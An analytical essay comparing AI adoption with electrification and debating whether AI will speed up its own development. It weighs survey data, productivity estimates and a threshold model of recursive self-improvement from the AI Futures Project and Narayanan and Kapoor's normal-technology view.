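The AI Futures Project predicted that time spent using AI would rise quickly. It has risen by something like 30% a year, but roughly three quarters of that growth came from new users and only a quarter from people relying on AI more. Dividing the second row by the first shows that the average user had AI's help in about 15% of working hours in 2024 and 16% in 2026, if users work about as many hours as everyone else.

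Factory motors are a useful comparison, although a share of motor capacity isn't the same as a share of working hours. Factories took about 16 years from their first electric motors to get close to 5% of their power from them. Workers were using generative AI for 6.3% of working hours about three and a half years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the decade after motors neared 5%, their share grew by about 17% a year. AI's share has grown faster from a similar level, but not by an order of magnitude. If it continued to grow at 30% a year, it would reach half of all working hours in about eight years, compared with the twenty years motors took to go from 5% to half.

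AI's early adoption looks much faster than electricity's, but the move to deeper use that follows looks only somewhat faster. This is roughly what one would expect if AI had avoided the delay that building power stations caused for electricity, but still faced the delay of learning to use the product.

The hours saved allow a rough comparison with Crafts's figures for earlier technologies. Time savings rose by 0.6 percentage points in just under two years. If workers had turned every saved hour into output, that would have added about 0.3 or 0.4 points a year to productivity growth. Steam added 0.38 points a year at its peak, and computing added 0.68 in the years when Solow saw no sign of it in the productivity statistics. The true figure for AI is probably lower. MHL News' *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports on a survey of small businesses in which 28% of workers said they used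 the saved time to avoid overtime or extra hours, and 23% used some of it for breaks or personal tasks.

Figures for firms are harder to interpret. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* reports that firms using AI to produce goods or services employed an estimated 11% of workers in late 2025, a percentage point less than shortly before, based on a US Census Bureau survey. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census question. These two estimates aren't comparable, because the first weights firms by their number of workers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026) reports that 66% of small businesses use AI. Goldman Sachs found 86% among small firms that had been through its own training programme,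 according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

A forecaster can find support for almost any speed of diffusion by choosing among these surveys. Changes within one survey are more informative than differences between surveys, but even those changes take time to interpret. Several trackers showed business use levelling off in late 2025, but it was too early to conclude that the boom had ended, since use reported in the survey of workers kept rising into 2026.

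None of this answers the AI Futures Project's point about the boldest adopters. The average American worker could use AI for an hour a week while a few companies used it for nearly everything. If those companies were making AI itself, the average would be the wrong measure to track.

### Does AI spare firms the trouble of reorganising?

If an AI system works like a new colleague, firms might not need to reorganise at all, and the main reason for electricity's delay would not apply to AI.

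Large companies still seem to face a delay between adopting AI and seeing its effect on profits. In *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The companies reported these figures themselves, and managers may not be able to tell how AI affected profits.

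An earlier survey of about 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia gave a similar result. According to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese trade report on the survey, 69% of firms used AI, but 89% of executives saw no effect on productivity over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. But 60% expected no effect, so the average depends on larger gains expected by a minority.

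Programming is a better test, since programmers have the most capable tools and leave detailed records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to a September 2026 description of their work by MIT Sloan.

A large gain in one task can lead to a much smaller gain in finished products. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the time needed for a release, and AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast. Deciding what to build, reviewing the code and testing it take as long as before. Coding now takes 13% of the old total and everything else still takes 64%, so a release needs 77% of the time it used to, and the team can put out 30% more releases. The 36% was chosen to fit, but it isn't implausible. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, this team could put out only 56% more releases.

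Kapoor and colleagues likewise say that automating part of a process shifts the bottleneck elsewhere. In the early years of factory motors, owners similarly gained little from cheaper power alone. Coding is a much larger part of making software than fuel was of making cloth, so programmers' gains have come sooner. Demand may be another limit, since the flat downloads suggest that people may not want many more programs than they already have.

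AI as Normal Technology adds two reasons why such gains might stay small. Earlier software has already automated many of the easy parts of office work, so the remaining bottlenecks are often legal or organisational. And in a competitive field like litigation, both sides can use AI to produce more documents without anyone being better off.

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found large differences in AI use between people with similar jobs, which suggests that AI does not fit in as easily as a person does. Standard measures of how much a job exposes workers to AI explained only about half of the variation in who used it. In the St. Louis Fed's article of the same title (2026), at least a fifth of workers used AI for more than 40% of job tasks, but at least half used it for less than 3%. Employers still matter a good deal. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which compares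 Europe and the United States, ties adoption closely to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage workers to use AI.

The survey of small businesses gives the AI Futures Project some support. About 19% of workers said that employees exploring tools on their own had mostly driven adoption, while 11% credited direction from the organisation. But only 6% of those who used AI were automating whole workflows with little human involvement. Similarly, Goldman Sachs found that only 15% of its small firms had fully integrated AI into their core operations. Workers can start using AI without the kind of committee that would decide whether to buy a sepsis tool, but so far it mostly helps them do their existing jobs in the same way.

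The closest precedent is the factory that bought electric motors but kept its line shafts, though that doesn't mean a productivity surge will follow. The same figures would appear if firms were slowly building up the unrecorded assets of the productivity J-curve, or if AI had only modest value to them. The figures also can't show what will happen once AI can do the reviewing, testing and planning in addition to the coding.

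### Does AI speed up its own development?

The AI Futures Project considers this the key disagreement, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't, because they think the main obstacles to powerful AI lie outside the laboratory. They acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the next generation of AI. People use the phrase loosely. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, points out in *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) that some writers apply it to any help that AI gives its developers, while others reserve it for a loop that runs without people or that makes growth faster than exponential.

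AI companies report that AI already helps them a lot, and nearly all of the figures are their own. *RSI Is the New AGI* cites Anthropic's claim that its model Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of its coding tool. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings. It also reported finding no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

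OpenAI's researchers have increased their use of AI just as sharply. The software developer Willison (2026) reproduces a chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. He guesses that the last steep rise began when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. But spending is only an input to research, and a laboratory could spend a hundred times as much on AI help and get either a small improvement or a very large one.

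Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to work out how much help would be enough. They ask when AI would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to the research effort, and more research produces better algorithms. The effect of going once round this loop depends on multiplying the strengths of its parts:

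return to research × extra research effort from capability × extra capability from algorithms > 1

For the first term, they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year, so they set the return at about 1, meaning that 10% more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 10% more efficient. For the last term, they find that making algorithms 10% more efficient raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 0.65 points. The loop sustains itself if those 0.65 points add at least another 10% to research effort, or about 15% per point.

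Nobody has measured the middle term directly, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly from Anthropic. Its engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive, when the company's models had gained about 16 points since early 2025. That is about 9% per point, below the threshold of 15%, and Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. To reach the threshold, the engineers would have had to become nearly twelve times as productive.

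Feedback below the threshold still has an effect. At 9% per point, an initial 10% improvement in algorithms leads to a further improvement of about 6%, then about 3%, and so on. The series adds up to a little under 25%. A loop of this strength more than doubles the benefit of each new idea people contribute, but it needs people to keep contributing them.

The result is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate, which includes improvements made after a model's initial training, in which algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. Using that estimate in their formula instead of the tripling lowers the threshold to about 7% per point, which the engineers' fourfold gain would exceed. If the real gain were only twofold, the top of the range in METR's own survey of technical workers, the result would be about 4% per point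 and would still fall short. The threshold could also be higher than first estimated, because research effort may be growing much faster than threefold a year, in which case each unit of effort is producing less. OpenAI said that the share of its research computing spent on running AI coding tools had grown a hundredfold in six months.

Cunningham and colleagues call their calibration very rough. They expect the middle term to rise because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. Two of them wrote in the METR note that they couldn't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. These numbers probably support no stronger conclusion than "below the threshold, but getting closer."

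Crossing the threshold might produce only a short burst of progress. If running a model involves two processes and AI can make only one of them cheaper, the other will eventually account for nearly all of the cost, and further progress on the first will hardly matter. Some improvements also have a ceiling. For example, software that already uses a chip at half of its possible efficiency can at most double its speed.

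Better algorithms may also depend on more computing power. Hans Gundlach and his colleagues found in 2025 that much of the progress in algorithms had helped mainly the largest training runs. If that continues, an AI researcher with a good idea could still have to wait for a new data centre. That would bring back one of the delays from electrification, because data centres need power, money and local approval. Local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

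Even a lasting acceleration could be narrow. AI might improve rapidly at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and making code run faster, without improving much at jobs where success is hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Progress inside AI laboratories would then be fast, as the AI Futures Project expects, while the wider economy changed slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

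Revenue can also create a feedback loop. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for the computing power and research that improve AI further. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which fully automating software research, along with 5% of research in other fields, leads to explosive growth within six years. This result depends on relationships drawn from recent trends in AI progress, and the simulation can't show whether they will hold.

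The record of economic growth is a better precedent for AI that helps improve AI than the factory motor is, because motors did little to help engineers design better motors. Past the threshold, AI would improve faster as it became more capable, much as the economy on Roodman's curve grows faster as it gets larger. In his account, more output supported more people, who produced more ideas, but this loop weakened once birth rates fell. Limited data, limited computing power and the parts of research that AI does badly could each weaken the AI loop in a similar way, though possibly within years rather than millennia.

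Critical mass, the atomic bomb's threshold, is a less helpful comparison because AI research still makes progress below its own threshold, and just above it the acceleration would start slowly. Someone watching the Epoch Capabilities Index might not be able to detect the change for some time.

### Evidence that can't settle the argument

In July 2025, some of the people who later wrote the joint article spent two days at a workshop looking for a near-term forecast on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. Both positions therefore predict much of the data since then, so it is weaker evidence for either one than it looks. The table gives one interpretation of what each side expects.

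| Observation | Narayanan and Kapoor | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| AI matches or beats experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 | Possible | Possible |
| AI still can't reliably book a flight in 2029 | No great surprise | No great surprise |
| Many people use AI, but it has little effect on most firms' profits | Expected | Expected before strong AGI |
| AI does a growing share of the work at AI companies | Expected, gradually | Expected |
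| AI research stays several times faster for a year or more without extra computing power | Not expected | Expected once AI automates the research |
| AI companies automate their research fully, but the economy changes slowly for decades | Consistent with their view | Not expected |

Only the events in the last two rows would separate the positions well, and neither has happened. The unchanged profits in McKinsey's survey support the view that present AI resembles electricity, but both sides already hold that view. Rapid progress on tests doesn't separate them well either. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the third version of ARC-AGI, a set of puzzle games that people can solve completely, up from about 0.5% for the best system in March. ARC Prize, which runs the test, counts the 62.7% as its like-for-like figure. The joint article had already named this test as one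 that AI might soon master.

Anthropic's failure to find a sustained doubling also fits both views. It counts somewhat against anyone who expected an intelligence explosion by 2026, but the AI Futures Project's members had put their median dates for strong AGI four to nine years later. If outsiders confirmed the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, it would be modest evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that automated AI research would increase only gradually. However, Anthropic's own models did the rating, and "leading" a piece of research under supervision could mean many things.

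Some tests would be more useful. An outside researcher could test an AI company's old and new models on the same research problems, with the same computing power, and measure how much sooner the new one helped a team finish. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish what they spend on staff, experiments and running AI for research. Those figures would replace several guesses in their formula. Economists could also look for firms that gained a lot from AI while changing little except their software.

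A commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* recalls Narayanan saying that he would significantly change his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Such a specific test is unusual in this debate, where both sides more often hold views compatible with a wide range of outcomes. The newsletter says that a breakthrough announced tomorrow shouldn't make readers doubt the normal-technology view, since that view concerns AI's effects and not its capabilities. Several more years of ordinary diffusion wouldn't require the AI Futures Project to revise its view much either, because it expects the economy to look ordinary until shortly before AI transforms it.
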